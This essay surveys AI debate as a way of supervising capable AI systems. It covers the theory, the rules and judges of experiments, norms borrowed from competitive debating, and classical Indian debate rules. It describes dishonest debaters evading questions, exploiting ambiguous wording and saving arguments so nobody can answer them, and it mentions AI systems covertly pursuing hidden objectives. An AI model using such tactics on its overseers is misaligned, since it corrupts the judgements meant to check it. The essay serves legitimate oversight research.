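# Cultural norms of argument in AI debate and its judges

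## How AI debate works and where norms of argument enter it

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily check. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge (a person or another AI model) reads the argument and picks the winner. Developers can use the verdict as a reward in training or as a check on an answer that nobody could assess unaided. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). It is a form of scalable oversight, a family of techniques that try to extend limited human judgement to systems more capable than the people judging them. In a 2026 interview with Tom Reed, Irving said he expects OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all to rely on some version of scalable oversight, alongside character training and a lot of monitoring.

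Every debate relies on shared standards for what counts as a good reason, an allowed move or a win. These standards are norms of argument, and they have varied across places and periods. If the verdict in an AI debate depends on them, a system that learns from verdicts also learns the norms of particular people. How far this happens depends on the debate's rules.

### The debate game

Both debaters see a question and state their answers, then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. The judge then reads the exchange and decides who won. The game is zero-sum, and training pushes each debater to win as often as possible. Irving and colleagues suggest telling the judge that the winner is the agent who "said the most useful true thing". After training, users can skip the debate and take the opening answer.

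The proposal rests on one claim: in this game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that holds, telling the truth is the best strategy, and debaters who practise against copies of themselves, as Go programs do, should drift towards it. Irving and colleagues treat the claim as something to test in each setting. They also point out a difference from a courtroom or a school debating contest. Nobody has to defend a falsehood, because both debaters choose their own answers and may choose the same one. (In their experiments they did assign one side to lie, to see whether honesty would win.)

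In their running example, a person asks where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead. Alice replies that the traveller can't go to Bali because their passport won't arrive in time, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If Alice has nothing to add, she resigns and Bob wins.

The dispute could have covered prices, beaches, flights and the weather in February, but it has narrowed to how long a passport office takes, which the judge can look up. The debaters never list the other considerations, and they don't need to if Alice is a strong player. A strong player would have raised a better objection to Bali if she had one, so Alice's choice of the passport is evidence that the rest of her case is no stronger.

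### Why a limited judge might be enough

Irving and colleagues support this intuition with an analogy from complexity theory, the part of computer science that sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them. They replace the human judge with a program H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Alone, H can settle the problems in the class P. If a single AI supplies evidence x for H to check, the range of problems grows to the class NP, where the answer to a question q is yes if there exists an x such that H accepts (q, x). When an opponent can reply with y, the answer is yes if there exists an x such that, for every y, H accepts (q, x, y).

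Each further turn adds another "there exists" or "for every". When the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate with perfect play can solve any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Most computer scientists believe PSPACE is far larger than NP, though nobody has proved it.

Counting prime numbers shows how a weak judge gets that far. Suppose Alice says there are seven primes from 1 to 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). Under the rules she must split her count, so she says there are four from 1 to 8 and three from 9 to 16. Because her total is wrong, at least one of these counts must be wrong too, and Bob points to the second. Alice splits it into one prime from 9 to 12 and two from 13 to 16, and Bob again points to the second. She then claims one prime in 13–14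 and one in 15–16, and Bob points to 15–16. Alice has to name a prime in that range and picks 15. The judge divides 15 by 3, sees that it isn't prime, and rules against her.

The judge did three small additions and one check. Each round halves the range, so a count over 2^100 numbers, too many for anyone to go through one by one, would take only a hundred rounds.

The proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who never errs. In 2020 Beth Barnes described a difficulty with the first assumption, the obfuscated arguments problem, in which a dishonest debater builds an argument whose flaw an equally powerful opponent cannot find. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and colleagues, 2025) gets around this difficulty for claims that break down into sub-claims stably enough that small errors in the parts do not overturn the whole. *How to Have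 a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same class of problems, with stronger guarantees.

The theory still largely makes the second assumption, which is the one that matters for norms of argument. It models human judgement as an oracle that takes in a question and returns yes or no. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol that treats the judge this way can do substantially better than theirs, and they conclude that further progress requires looking inside the oracle. A single oracle gives a single human judgement on each question. Two judges with different standards are two different oracles, and the proofs don't imply that both would decide the same debate the same way.

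### Where a norm of argument can change the verdict

In the prime-counting game, arithmetic leaves the players nothing to quarrel over except the numbers. The vacation debate has no such protection.

Suppose the judge confirms Bob's claim that an expedited passport takes two weeks. The judge must still decide whether that fact wins Bob the debate. One judge might think it does, because the trip is possible. Another might think that a plan with no margin for delay is a bad plan, or give more weight to a cousin's story about a lost application than to the official figure. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) makes the general point that exposing a flaw helps only if the judge recognises it as a flaw.

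The rules on concession are less obvious. Under the 2018 rules, a debate ends when one debater expects no further statement to help and resigns, not when the judge feels sure. A debater who switches arguments also admits defeat, so if Alice hears about Bali and says "Wait, no…Hawaii!", she loses immediately. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that this is unnatural among people, who learn from each other as they talk, but argue that fully trained debaters would already be using their best arguments. Even so, the rule may penalise the suggestion that would help the traveller most.

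Silence can also count as an admission. In a game they built around a hidden photograph, each debater may reveal one pixel to the judge, and a debater who doesn't use that pixel to refute a claim about the picture in effect concedes it. Rules of this kind affect results. In a first test with handwritten digits, forcing the liar to commit to one false answer in advance raised the honest player's win rate from 59.7% to 85.2% when the judge saw four pixels.

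Norms of argument also determine who bears the burden of proof. When Alice says the passport won't arrive in time, she might have to give the judge evidence about processing times, or Bob might have to show that they are short. The 2018 paper assigns the burden case by case. A critic who attacks a proof thousands of pages long must name the first mistake, and cannot switch to another line if that objection fails. A debater who says the question is too hard to answer must show why. Alice could argue that Alaska and Bali are too different to compare, and Bob would then have to produce an advantage of Bali that no advantage of Alaska offsets. Irving and colleagues warn that debate is useless if "we can never know" is a winning answer.

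This problem arose in a rehearsal with human debaters. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) prints the transcript of a debate on how fast quantum computers can solve a certain logic problem. The honest debater demanded that the liar write out the matrix that the supposed algorithm depended on, and took the refusal as a sign of bluffing. The liar replied that the matrix was far too large to write out and that an implicit definition was enough. For a while, the two were arguing about accepted practice in the field in front of lay judges. The judges eventually identified the liar, but a judge who thought the demand unreasonable would have had to discount a good part of the honest debater's case.

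Norms also determine which moves a debater can make. A competitive debater who leaves an opponent's argument unanswered is penalized. In AI debate, exposing one flaw is enough to win, even if the opponent made several other points, because otherwise a short debate could not stand in for the full tree of arguments. Irving and colleagues expect that judges may find this hard to accept, because someone who heard one moving point and one misleading one may go on believing the moving one.

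Li and colleagues add a rule that lets a debater defeat an opponent's argument by objecting that it is too sensitive to small errors. Suppose a claim holds if most of the published papers on a subject are sound and support it. If Alice says that two thirds of them do, and the claim is false, then she must have misdescribed at least a sixth of all the papers. Bob can pick a paper at random from her two thirds and has at least a one in four chance (1/6 divided by 2/3) of catching her. If she says that 50 papers out of 99 support the claim, a single bad paper overturns it, and Bob would have to check all 50. Under the new rule, he can object to the argument's sensitivity instead, and she loses. Li and colleagues call the restriction very natural where each step relies on fuzzy human judgement. The rule is sensible, but it is also a norm about what a good argument looks like, and it prevents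 Alice from winning with this argument even when the claim is true and rests on 50 papers out of 99.

Finally, someone has to accept the question as suitable for debate. Debating how a coin landed is pointless if the judge can never see the coin. The formal theory covers only questions whose correct answer is yes or no, but in the natural-language game an answer can be any sentence, including "the question is badly put". The judge again decides whether that can be the most useful true thing to say.

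### Strong judges, weak judges and culture

How well debate works depends a good deal on the judge. Irving and Askell describe debate as an amplifier. Compared with unaided judgement, it improves the verdicts of a biased judge who is willing to adjust when someone points out the bias, but worsens those of a judge who welcomes statements that flatter the bias, since the debaters learn to supply them. That suggests debate works above some threshold of judge ability and fails below it. They call this only an intuition, and warn that the zone between success and failure could be very wide or that the threshold could differ greatly from one question to another. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), which had 507 human participants, reports the difference stated in its title, and this fits the idea of a threshold.

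To find out which side of the threshold people are on, Irving and Askell put seven questions to social scientists:

1. How well do people judge by default, without training?
2. Can researchers tell good judges from bad ones?
3. Does skill at judging carry over from one subject to another?
4. Can training improve it?
5. Which kinds of question do people answer better?
6. Would limits on the debaters, such as allowing only calm factual statements, make judging easier?
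7. How can people work together to judge better?

None of the seven is about judges who hold different norms of argument, though such differences would affect several of the answers. One way they suggest of finding good judges is to compare each person's verdicts with those of other judges. Where norms differ, that filter would favour whichever norm most of the judges share. (They do warn that any filter might bring in bias.)

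The paper discusses culture as a difference in values. Irving and Askell write that values may vary across cultures and legal systems, so no learned model of them will fit everywhere. They add that some correct answers depend on the community. In a trust game, one player hands money to another, who decides how much to give back, and returning at least half may be right in one community but not in another. They also expect some disagreements between cultures to remain after any amount of reflection. In those cases they want an AI system to choose an action that is reasonable on either view, or to leave the matter to further human deliberation. These differences all concern what people want or expect of each other, whereas the paper treats evaluating arguments as a skill that some people have more of than others.

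The UK's AI Security Institute has since built part of its research agenda on these questions. Its *Cognitive Science* agenda includes questions such as whether to weight judges by their confidence, whether to pool their answers, and whether discussion or extra time helps. The agenda lists idiosyncratic priors, limited attention and moral blind spots among the sources of systematic error, but not cultural differences.

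### Sub-questions that stay matters of judgement

Differences between judges matter mainly when a debate does not end, as the one about primes does, in something anyone can check. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that many debates will be of this kind. It separates crisp tasks, where success is verifiable and experts reliably agree, from fuzzy tasks, which lack clear criteria and on which reasonable experts may disagree. Some fuzzy tasks are easy, such as deciding whether a picture contains a bus, but those on which human judgement is systematically flawed are a problem.

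The main example Bowkis and colleagues give is whether a new AI system is scheming, that is, covertly pursuing a hidden objective. Releasing the system to find out would be unsafe, so researchers study stand-ins, including smaller models with deliberately planted faults. A debate about the system's safety may then narrow to a question such as how relevant one of those experiments is to the new system. That question is much smaller than the original, but nobody can look up the answer, and specialists may well disagree about it. According to Bowkis and colleagues, current protocols assume that a single person can judge every sub-question clearly and correctly. They still think breaking a problem down is worthwhile if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but they don't know how often that is the case.

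Putting the parts back together is a separate difficulty. Ten papers that each suggest a system is safe make a strong case if they are independent, but a much weaker one if they all share a false assumption. The 2018 paper already acknowledged that a debate follows one line of evidence while many judgements depend on combining several, and that its method works perfectly only when the combination is as simple as addition. A judge who wants to weigh the evidence as a whole therefore has some reason to distrust a verdict based on a single line of it.

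Most tests of debate use questions with known answers, because experimenters need those answers to score the judges' verdicts. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), for instance, keeps to verifiable domains, where differences in norms of argument are least likely to show.

Irving returned to the judge's errors in a 2025 post, *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*. He separates the structure of a debate (whether it uses counterarguments, when it consults a human, how the judges train) from the human answers at its end points. Norms of argument can enter through either. He then assumes that people answer at most a small fraction of questions wrongly, though no one knows which ones, and lets Bob overrule the judge on up to that fraction. Alice then wins only if her argument still holds after Bob has overruled those answers.

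Irving points out that the fraction depends on which questions are counted. People may seldom err on the questions they normally meet, while trained debaters steer towards unusual ones where the errors are concentrated. The same reasoning applies to differences between judges. Two groups could agree on 99 of 100 ordinary questions and still disagree on a large share of the questions where debates end, because a debater who is losing on the facts gains by steering towards a point where the judge's norms help. When a reader asked how anyone could measure the error rate without an answer key, Irving suggested comparing judges with larger, more expert teams who take more time. That should catch mistakes, but it is less clear how it would help when two groups disagree about what a good reason is, since each could assemble its own team of experts.

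## The rules and judges used in AI debate experiments

The 2018 proposal leaves much of the game unspecified, including how long a statement may be, who speaks first, how a judge should interpret silence, and who the judge will be. Experimenters have settled these points in different ways since 2019 and usually explain their choices, most often by citing a fault they had seen or expected in a debater or a judge. However, they adopted some rules from competitive debating with little justification.

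### Pinning a debater down

In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI staged debates between people, who stood in for advanced AI systems. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes how the rules changed as each version failed. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside melts. One debater defended the right answer and the other a clearly worse one. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes.

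At first the debaters alternated free-text statements of up to 350 characters. The team planned to show the transcripts to workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, but worried that the workers rushed. Debates still failed when the judges were smart and motivated, could question the debaters, and spent about an hour on the task. The dishonest debater ignored questions, pretended not to understand them, or replied with new ones, and the judge lost track of which objections had been answered.

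The team therefore split the debate into rounds. In each round, both debaters support their position at the same time with two to four claims, in at most 250 characters. Each then objects to parts of the other's argument, and the other concedes or challenges each objection. A conceded objection becomes part of the argument, while a challenged one can become the subject of the next round. The judge rules on the last, narrowest dispute, and that ruling settles the whole debate. Debaters routinely concede points under these rules, whereas under the 2018 rules a debater who switches arguments has lost.

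Short statements created a new problem, because few ideas in physics fit into 250 characters without some vagueness. One debater argued that when air escapes from an iceberg, "the iceberg" sinks lower and its displacement (the water it pushes aside) increases, so the tub overflows. The displacement does increase if "the iceberg" means the ice alone, though the tub need not overflow, but it doesn't change if the term means the ice and the air together. The debater switched between the two meanings to suit each objection.

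The team's remedy was cross-examination. A debater may put a question of up to 200 characters to a copy of the opponent from the moment the opponent wrote the disputed words. The copy doesn't know which objection is coming, so it can't choose the convenient meaning. If it says "the ice alone", the honest debater attacks the step from there to the overflow. If it says "ice and air", the honest debater points out that the air escapes rather than sinks. The questioner may ask roughly ten times and show the judge the most useful answer, which also exposes inconsistent replies. Nobody can copy a human debater, so the people in these debates had to go back and replay a round when an answer had shifted.

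Lawyers and competitive debaters also cross-examine, but Barnes and colleagues justify the cross-examination rule by its effect on ambiguity. In the theory, it extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time. A debater who replies that a claim "is framed in the wrong way" and is neither true nor false can't use that claim afterwards, and the opponent can show the reply to the judge. This is sensible when a debater is stalling, but it leaves little room for one who sincerely thinks the question is confused.

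The team told judges to assume that at least one debater never lies or misleads. Under this assumption, any claim both debaters accept is true, and a debater whom the evidence shows to be lying or misleading should lose. The team preferred this to having judges weigh the overall strength of the two cases, because detecting a lie can be much easier. Judges who follow the instruction therefore don't do what many people would regard as the main part of judging.

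### Quotations and the burden of proof

Later experiments mostly used questions about a text instead of physics questions. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues ran one at New York University, described in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). Two debaters have read a science-fiction story, and a judge who has not read it must choose between two answers to a question about it. The debaters may quote the story, and the software highlights genuine quotations so that the judge knows the words appear in it. Each turn allows 750 characters, of which 250 may be quotation.

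Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, kept the stories but used language models as debaters. Their software checks each quotation against the text, ignoring punctuation and capitalization, and marks it as verified or unverified. They told the judge to trust only verified quotations. They told the debaters that repeating a quotation brings no advantage and that they should point out when an opponent offers no quotations.

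The rule is needed because a judge who has never seen the story can't tell an accurate summary from an invented one, so without checked quotations a liar could make up a different plot. Khan and colleagues expect other subjects to need other kinds of evidence, such as experimental data in physics. In debates about stories, the rule rewards a debater who can find a telling sentence, but it helps less when the answer depends on tone or on what the story leaves unsaid. Among the debates that human judges got wrong, they found that the correct answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations in 26% and required large inferences beyond the text in 14%. (A single mistake could have several causes.) Of the 16 judges who answered a survey, 81% said they relied mostly on quotations.

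Both teams compared debate with consultancy, in which a judge questions a single expert arguing for an answer that is correct half the time. With human debaters at New York University, judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. When GPT-4 argued instead, the difference disappeared (78% for debate and 80% for consultancy), which Michael and colleagues attributed partly to how badly the model argued for wrong answers. Khan and colleagues used stronger models and a procedure that picked the most persuasive of 16 drafts. Their human judges were right in 88% of debates and 78% of consultancies, and their language model judges in 76% and 54%.

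The two teams' results also concern a judge's burden of proof. In the New York experiment, the judge gives a probability for each answer and may stay at 50–50. Samuel Bowman, a co-author of the paper, explained in a talk, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, that a judge may think debater A did much better and answered every point, yet stay at 50–50 because A hasn't given a fully satisfactory reason to believe the answer. A tournament judge would normally have to give A the win.

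Michael and colleagues also dropped the 2018 rule that a debater caught lying automatically loses. They reasoned that honest people misread stories and that a judge can't always tell whether a statement was a lie. They asked judges only to work out which answer the question's writer had marked as correct, and watched which norms developed. Judges usually turned strongly against a debater caught in an obvious lie, although nobody had told them to. In at least one debate, the honest debater lied on purpose, believing it would help.

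### Turns, lengths and the last word

Most designers let the debaters speak at the same time, at least to begin with. In the New York debates, the judge speaks first, giving an initial probability and any early thoughts. The debaters then give simultaneous opening statements, and after that the judge and the two debaters take turns. The judge sees neither debater's latest speech until both are in, because liars tend to take longer and the delay could reveal who is lying. Khan and colleagues used three simultaneous rounds and found that letting human judges interrupt with questions made no difference to accuracy.

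Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment*, tested the effect of speaking order. They used 145 moral dilemmas and other contested questions, with three turns of about 200 words for each debater and a language model as judge. When the debaters spoke in sequence, the verdicts significantly favoured whoever went second. The second debater sees the other's latest argument before replying, and has a last word that nobody can answer. Both the measured bias and this built-in advantage support having debaters speak simultaneously, although that format is a poor fit for debates in which one party asks and the other answers.

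Khan and colleagues capped each speech at 150 words for two reasons: LLM judges tend to favour longer arguments, and the cap gave judges the same amount to read in debate and in consultancy. The LLM judges also favoured certain positions, so the team showed them each debate twice, with the positions swapped. Human judges showed little of that bias. In a survey taken before the team enforced any length limit, 56% of its human judges said longer arguments were easier to judge.

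The New York experiment instead penalized judges for long debates. The judge's score was log₂(p) − 0.05t, where p is the judge's final probability for the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge asked to continue. Before the penalty, a judge who finishes at 80% on the right answer gets −0.32 and one who finishes at 90% gets −0.15, so the improvement is worth three more rounds but not four. The score affected judges' places on a leaderboard, not their pay. Given enough rounds, the debaters could reveal the whole story, but Michael and colleagues wanted to know what debate can do for a supervisor with little time. The penalty also made some judges hasty. In 25% of the debates with a wrong verdict, the judge had stopped after a single round, before either debater could reply to the other.

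### Whether a debater may agree

Michael, Khan and their colleagues assigned answers to the debaters rather than letting them choose, so that every debate had one right side and one wrong side and the experimenters could count correct verdicts. Some language models that had learned to be honest conceded when they were assigned a wrong answer. Khan and colleagues explicitly told them not to, because if the debater on the wrong side always concedes, the judge looks perfect but the protocol is useless when nobody knows the answer.

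Kenton and colleagues (2024) extended the experiments to mathematics, coding, logic and questions with images, and added an "open" debate in which one debater picks a position and the other must oppose it. According to the summary in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, debate's gains over consultancy were smaller than in earlier work, and its effects were weak or absent where the judge could see all the information.

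*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) lets the debaters agree. One model, the proposer, writes a solution and argues for it. A second, the critic, reads the solution and decides whether it is right. Both then give two rounds of simultaneous speeches, and neither may change position. A weaker model judges whether the solution is correct, and both debaters can win or both can lose. The paper compares this with a consultancy, in which the proposer argues alone for its solution. The experiments used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles, and the judge could see each problem in full.

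Debate improved the judge's macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well the judge handles correct and incorrect solutions, in three of the five pairings of debater and judge. It rose by 14.0 points with Gemini 3.1 Pro debating and Gemini 3 Flash judging, and by 15.7 points with Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5. With two sizes of Qwen3.5 it rose by 14.0 points under the main prompt but by 7.3 under a simpler one, so the wording of the instructions mattered. The other two pairings showed no effect (+1.4 and −0.2). Most of the benefit came from judges who stopped accepting wrong solutions. A single independent critique produced nearly all of the improvement, and removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference.

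The study explains the split by proposing that debate helps only when the critic is better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge treats the critic's statements as claims to check. In the two pairings where debate failed, the judges checked far less once a critic had spoken, and treated its disagreement as testimony to summarise. The explanation is tentative because there were only five pairings, and the three successful ones were also the most capable. Still, it suggests that norms of argument affect results even among machines, on tasks where software can settle who was right, since a judge gains nothing from this protocol if it defers to a knowledgeable critic.

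### Rules from competitive debating

Early AI debate experiments drew both participants and rules from competitive debate. Michael and colleagues recruited from their university's debate team because they wanted the strongest debaters available. They also had judges rate how well speakers "clashed", a competitive debate term for engaging directly with an opponent's points, and counted "lack of clash" among the errors honest debaters make.

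The borrowing is most explicit in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025). The study tested whether models are overconfident, so the verdicts were secondary. Ten models debated six policy motions adapted from the World Schools Debating Championships, an international contest for school teams. Each motion came with a burden of proof for each side. Each debate had an opening, a rebuttal and a final speech, and the debaters' instructions included a long list of criteria that the judge would apply.

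One criterion is that "dropped arguments are considered conceded". This rewards coverage, so a debater with five passable points can beat a debater with one excellent point who leaves two of the five unanswered. It is nearly the reverse of the 2018 rule, under which exposing a single flaw is enough to win. The criteria also discount late replies to early arguments, which favours debaters who respond at once over those who think of their best answer later. A debater who shifts position loses credibility, which rewards consistency even when the debater ought to have changed their mind.

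The instructions also rank evidence. Specific statistics, named examples and cases with dates come first, then expert testimony with clear sources, and finally general examples and unsupported theoretical claims. A specific statistic therefore outranks the opinion of an expert with thirty years' experience. A debater may also argue from a principle, but has to explain why it is valid and how it applies. The judge must also ignore "speaking style, rhetoric, and presentation", so a debater gains nothing from eloquence or courtesy.

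Prasad and Nguyen give reasons for some of these rules. Debaters must quote the claim they are attacking so they can't ignore or misrepresent it. Opening speeches are simultaneous so the experimenters can record each model's confidence before it meets any opposing argument. In later rounds, neither side sees the other's current speech, to prevent a first-mover advantage. They say the overall structure keeps debates on substance. That is a fair reason for ignoring delivery, but it doesn't explain why silence should count as agreement or why a statistic should outrank an expert. Those two rules look more like habits from tournament debating, where judges have to compare many arguments in little time.

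A 2026 forum post by a former high-school debater, *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, recommends borrowing much more from American policy debate. In that format, two teams of two people give four speeches per team. The first four speeches, called constructives, build the cases, and a three-minute cross-examination follows each one. In the last four, called rebuttals, debaters may not introduce new arguments. The affirmative side has the burden of proof and in return speaks first and last.

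The post addresses a problem found in recent experiments that trained models by having them debate copies of themselves. Critics learned to save their best criticism for the final turn, when nobody could answer it. Banning new arguments in rebuttal removes the incentive to do this, but it also rewards whoever can foresee the whole dispute at the start. Policy debaters have adapted to their time limits by reading aloud at about 300 words a minute, and the post raises the question of whether models under a limit on tokens, the units of text they process, would invent something similar.

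Two former competitors who now work on AI debate were doubtful in the comments. David Africa, a champion in parliamentary formats, thought competitive debating teaches more about how debate fails than about what it can achieve. He described speakers who misuse phrases such as "structural reasons", or talk very fast, because judges reward it. Ethan Elasky, joint first author of *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, competed in Lincoln-Douglas, an American one-on-one format. He objected that AI debate is meant to explore trees of argument far too large to set out in an opening speech, so a format that requires complete opening cases can handle only a much narrower class of problems. He also said that the most competitive American formats have decayed into games in which debaters often don't discuss the announced topic at all.

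Elasky did suggest borrowing something smaller, a rule that debaters must make each argument in their first speech or in direct response to something new, with the judge enforcing it. The post's author conceded that the basis for the proposal was "all one American reference" and mentioned legal rules from other cultures as another place to look.

### Who has judged

Much of the record comes from people who designed the rules or had already learned to debate under similar ones. OpenAI's team tested its 2019 rules mostly on itself before trying outsiders. In *Debate update*, their account of the follow-up work, Barnes and Christiano thank four people who took part in many debates and also helped think through the problems.

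In the New York experiment, 19 people served as both debaters and judges, all of them employed by the university at the time. Twelve were undergraduates on the debate team, and six were members of the research team, three of whom had also debated competitively. The last was a master's student who had studied Jewish legal reasoning and argumentation for six years. Fifteen of the 19 had at least a year of competitive debating experience. This makes the norm against lying harder to interpret, because it may develop wherever people judge debates, or these judges may have brought it from competitive debating.

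Michael and colleagues compare debate to the adversarial trial used in common-law countries such as the United States and the United Kingdom. They acknowledge its critics, who complain of unequal resources, ambushes and distorted facts, and consider the alternative of an inquisitorial system, in which a neutral magistrate gathers the evidence. They set that system aside for AI because a neutral magistrate needs a motive to seek the truth, and giving an AI system that motive is the problem debate is supposed to solve.

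Khan and colleagues hired 30 judges through Pareto, a platform that recruits annotators by referral, and kept 21 after a test. They selected judges by how much they agreed with each other and how well they explained their verdicts, to avoid using the correct answers for selection. Like the filter that Irving and Askell suggested, this can favour whichever norm most judges share. They compared the remaining judges on accuracy, confidence and calibration (how well confidence matches accuracy), but not by country or language.

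The choice of questions also kept disagreement low. Barnes and colleagues wanted questions with one clearly right answer, and if they noticed a reasonable case for a second, they hoped to change the question's set-up to rule it out. They also wanted answers that rest on understanding, so they decided to avoid questions like one about slinkies, where videos showed what happens but no debater could easily explain it. Khan and colleagues used a question about a story only if every reader with unlimited time had chosen the same answer and called the question unambiguous. Prasad and Nguyen used contested questions, as did Carro and colleagues, and language models gave all the verdicts in those debates.

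Prasad and Nguyen used six judges for each debate, two copies each of three models, and all six agreed only 38.3% of the time. The side opposing the motion won 71.7% of debates, although the designers had tried to balance the topics. Model judges also differ from human judges. Khan and colleagues gave people debates by two weaker models that LLM judges had ranked far apart, and the people did about equally well with both.

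None of these experiments gave the same debates to groups of judges from different cultures. Carro and colleagues describe the closest design, by Rahman and colleagues (2025), in which human judges held either mainstream or sceptical beliefs about COVID-19 and climate change. Those judges may not have differed over what makes a good reason. A 2026 experiment by Carro and colleagues admitted only native English speakers.

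| Experiment | Source of the rules | Judges | Language of the debates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barnes and colleagues (2019 debates) | The 2018 theory, then repairs for evasion and ambiguity | Online workers at first, then more motivated judges and mostly the team itself | English |
| Michael and colleagues | The 2018 proposal with its penalty for lying removed | 19 university employees, 15 with experience of competitive debating | English |
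| Khan and colleagues | The New York design, with limits added against the biases of LLM judges | 21 hired annotators; language models | English |
| Kenton and colleagues | Earlier AI debate experiments, plus a free choice of side for one debater | Language models | English |
| Prasad and Nguyen | Competitive debating | Six LLM judges, from three models | English |
| Carro and colleagues (2025) | Earlier AI debate experiments, in simultaneous and sequential versions | One language model | English |
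| *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* | A proposer and a critic who may agree | Five language models, each weaker than its debaters | English, with code and visual puzzles |

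## Classical Indian debate and its conditions of defeat

Scholars in India wrote down rules for winning and losing debates many centuries before the tournament formats that AI researchers have borrowed. Public debates were common there from about the fifth century BCE, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic in Classical Indian Philosophy*, and Buddhist scriptures describe many of them at length.

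The most influential rulebook is the Nyāyasūtra, a collection of very short sayings traditionally attributed to a sage named Gautama. It is the founding text of Nyāya, a school of philosophy concerned with logic and knowledge. Nobody knows when Gautama lived, and scholars' estimates for the text span more than a thousand years. The sayings are hard to follow alone, so Jha translates them in *Gautama's Nyayasutras* (1939) together with an early commentary by Vātsyāyana, which supplies most of the examples.

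The first saying lists sixteen topics and states that understanding them leads to the highest good. Seven of the topics concern debate. Three are kinds of debate, and the other four are kinds of fault: false reasons, quibbles, misleading objections and conditions of defeat.

### Three kinds of debate

In *vāda*, or joint inquiry, people examine a thesis and its opposite to find out which is true. The Nyāyasūtra recommends holding *vāda* with teachers, pupils, fellow students and others who wish the inquirer well. The inquirer may take part without defending a view of their own.

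*Jalpa* is debate aimed at winning. Both sides still defend a thesis with proper arguments, but they may also use quibbles, misleading objections and conditions of defeat, as Prets (2000) translates the definition in *Theories of Debate, Proof and Counter-Proof in the Early Indian Dialectical Tradition*. *Vitaṇḍā* is jalpa in which one side only attacks, without putting forward a thesis of its own.

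| | Aim | Allowed moves | Ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vāda | To find the truth | Five-part arguments that rest on accepted sources of knowledge and fit the speaker's own doctrine | The participants settle the question |
| Jalpa | To win | The moves of vāda, plus quibbles, misleading objections and appeals to the conditions of defeat | One debater meets a condition of defeat |
| Vitaṇḍā | To win | The moves of jalpa, but one side only attacks | As in jalpa, though the attacker can win without having proved anything |

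Sudo (2021) reports that nearly all Indian schools drew a basic distinction between people who debate to find the truth and people who debate to win. AI debate combines the two, because it is zero-sum like jalpa (debate to win), but its designers want the result of vāda (debate to find the truth).

### The five-part argument

Nyāya writers set out a complete argument in five steps. The standard example concerns a distant hill:

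1. Thesis: there is fire on the hill.
2. Reason: because there is smoke on it.
3. Example: where there is smoke there is fire, as in a kitchen.
4. Application: the hill has smoke of that kind.
5. Conclusion: therefore there is fire on the hill.

A reader trained on Aristotle could do without the last two steps. They make more sense in speech, because they bring the listener back from the kitchen to the hill and conclude the argument.

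The Nyāyasūtra defines the example as something about which ordinary people and trained investigators have the same idea. Everyone has seen smoke and fire together in a kitchen, so an opponent who rejects the general rule must also account for the kitchen. A contrasting example, such as a lake with neither fire nor smoke, can serve the same purpose. Without any agreed case, the speaker has asserted that smoke and fire are connected but hasn't tied the claim to anything both parties accept.

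This requirement also restricts what a debater can prove. Vātsyāyana considers the claim of a rival school, Sāṃkhya, that everything in the manifest world comes from a single source, as cups come from clay. The debater's example must come from outside the disputed cases, but a claim about everything leaves nothing outside. If the debater exempts some object to use as an agreed example, the claim no longer covers everything, and without an example the reason has no support.

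An argument can have all its parts and still not settle the question. The Caraka-saṃhitā, an early medical compendium with a chapter on debate, gives two opposing proofs about the self. In one, the self is eternal because nothing produced it, like space. In the other, it is not eternal, because the senses can perceive it, like a pot. The compendium doesn't identify an error in either. Prets concludes that a proof at this stage served to justify a thesis but did not guarantee its truth. Much of Nyāya's work on bad arguments can be read as an attempt to determine which of two such proofs should count.

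### False reasons, quibbles and misleading objections

Nyāya recognises five false reasons. An inconclusive reason can be present even when the conclusion is false. Fire does not prove smoke, for instance, because a red-hot iron ball has fire without smoke. A contradictory reason conflicts with a doctrine the speaker has accepted. A counterbalanced reason leaves the question as open as before. An unproved reason itself needs proof, as when the "smoke" on the hill might be mist. A mistimed reason comes too late to support the conclusion.

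A quibble is an objection to something the speaker didn't mean. One kind is verbal, and the usual example depends on the Sanskrit word *nava*, which means both "new" and "nine". One person remarks that a boy has a new blanket, and the other objects that he has only one, not nine. Another kind stretches a general remark until it becomes absurd. A third takes a figure of speech literally, as when someone says the stands are shouting and the opponent replies that only the people in them can shout. A quibbler shifts the meaning of someone else's words, unlike the debater in the OpenAI team's iceberg debate, who shifted the meaning of his own.

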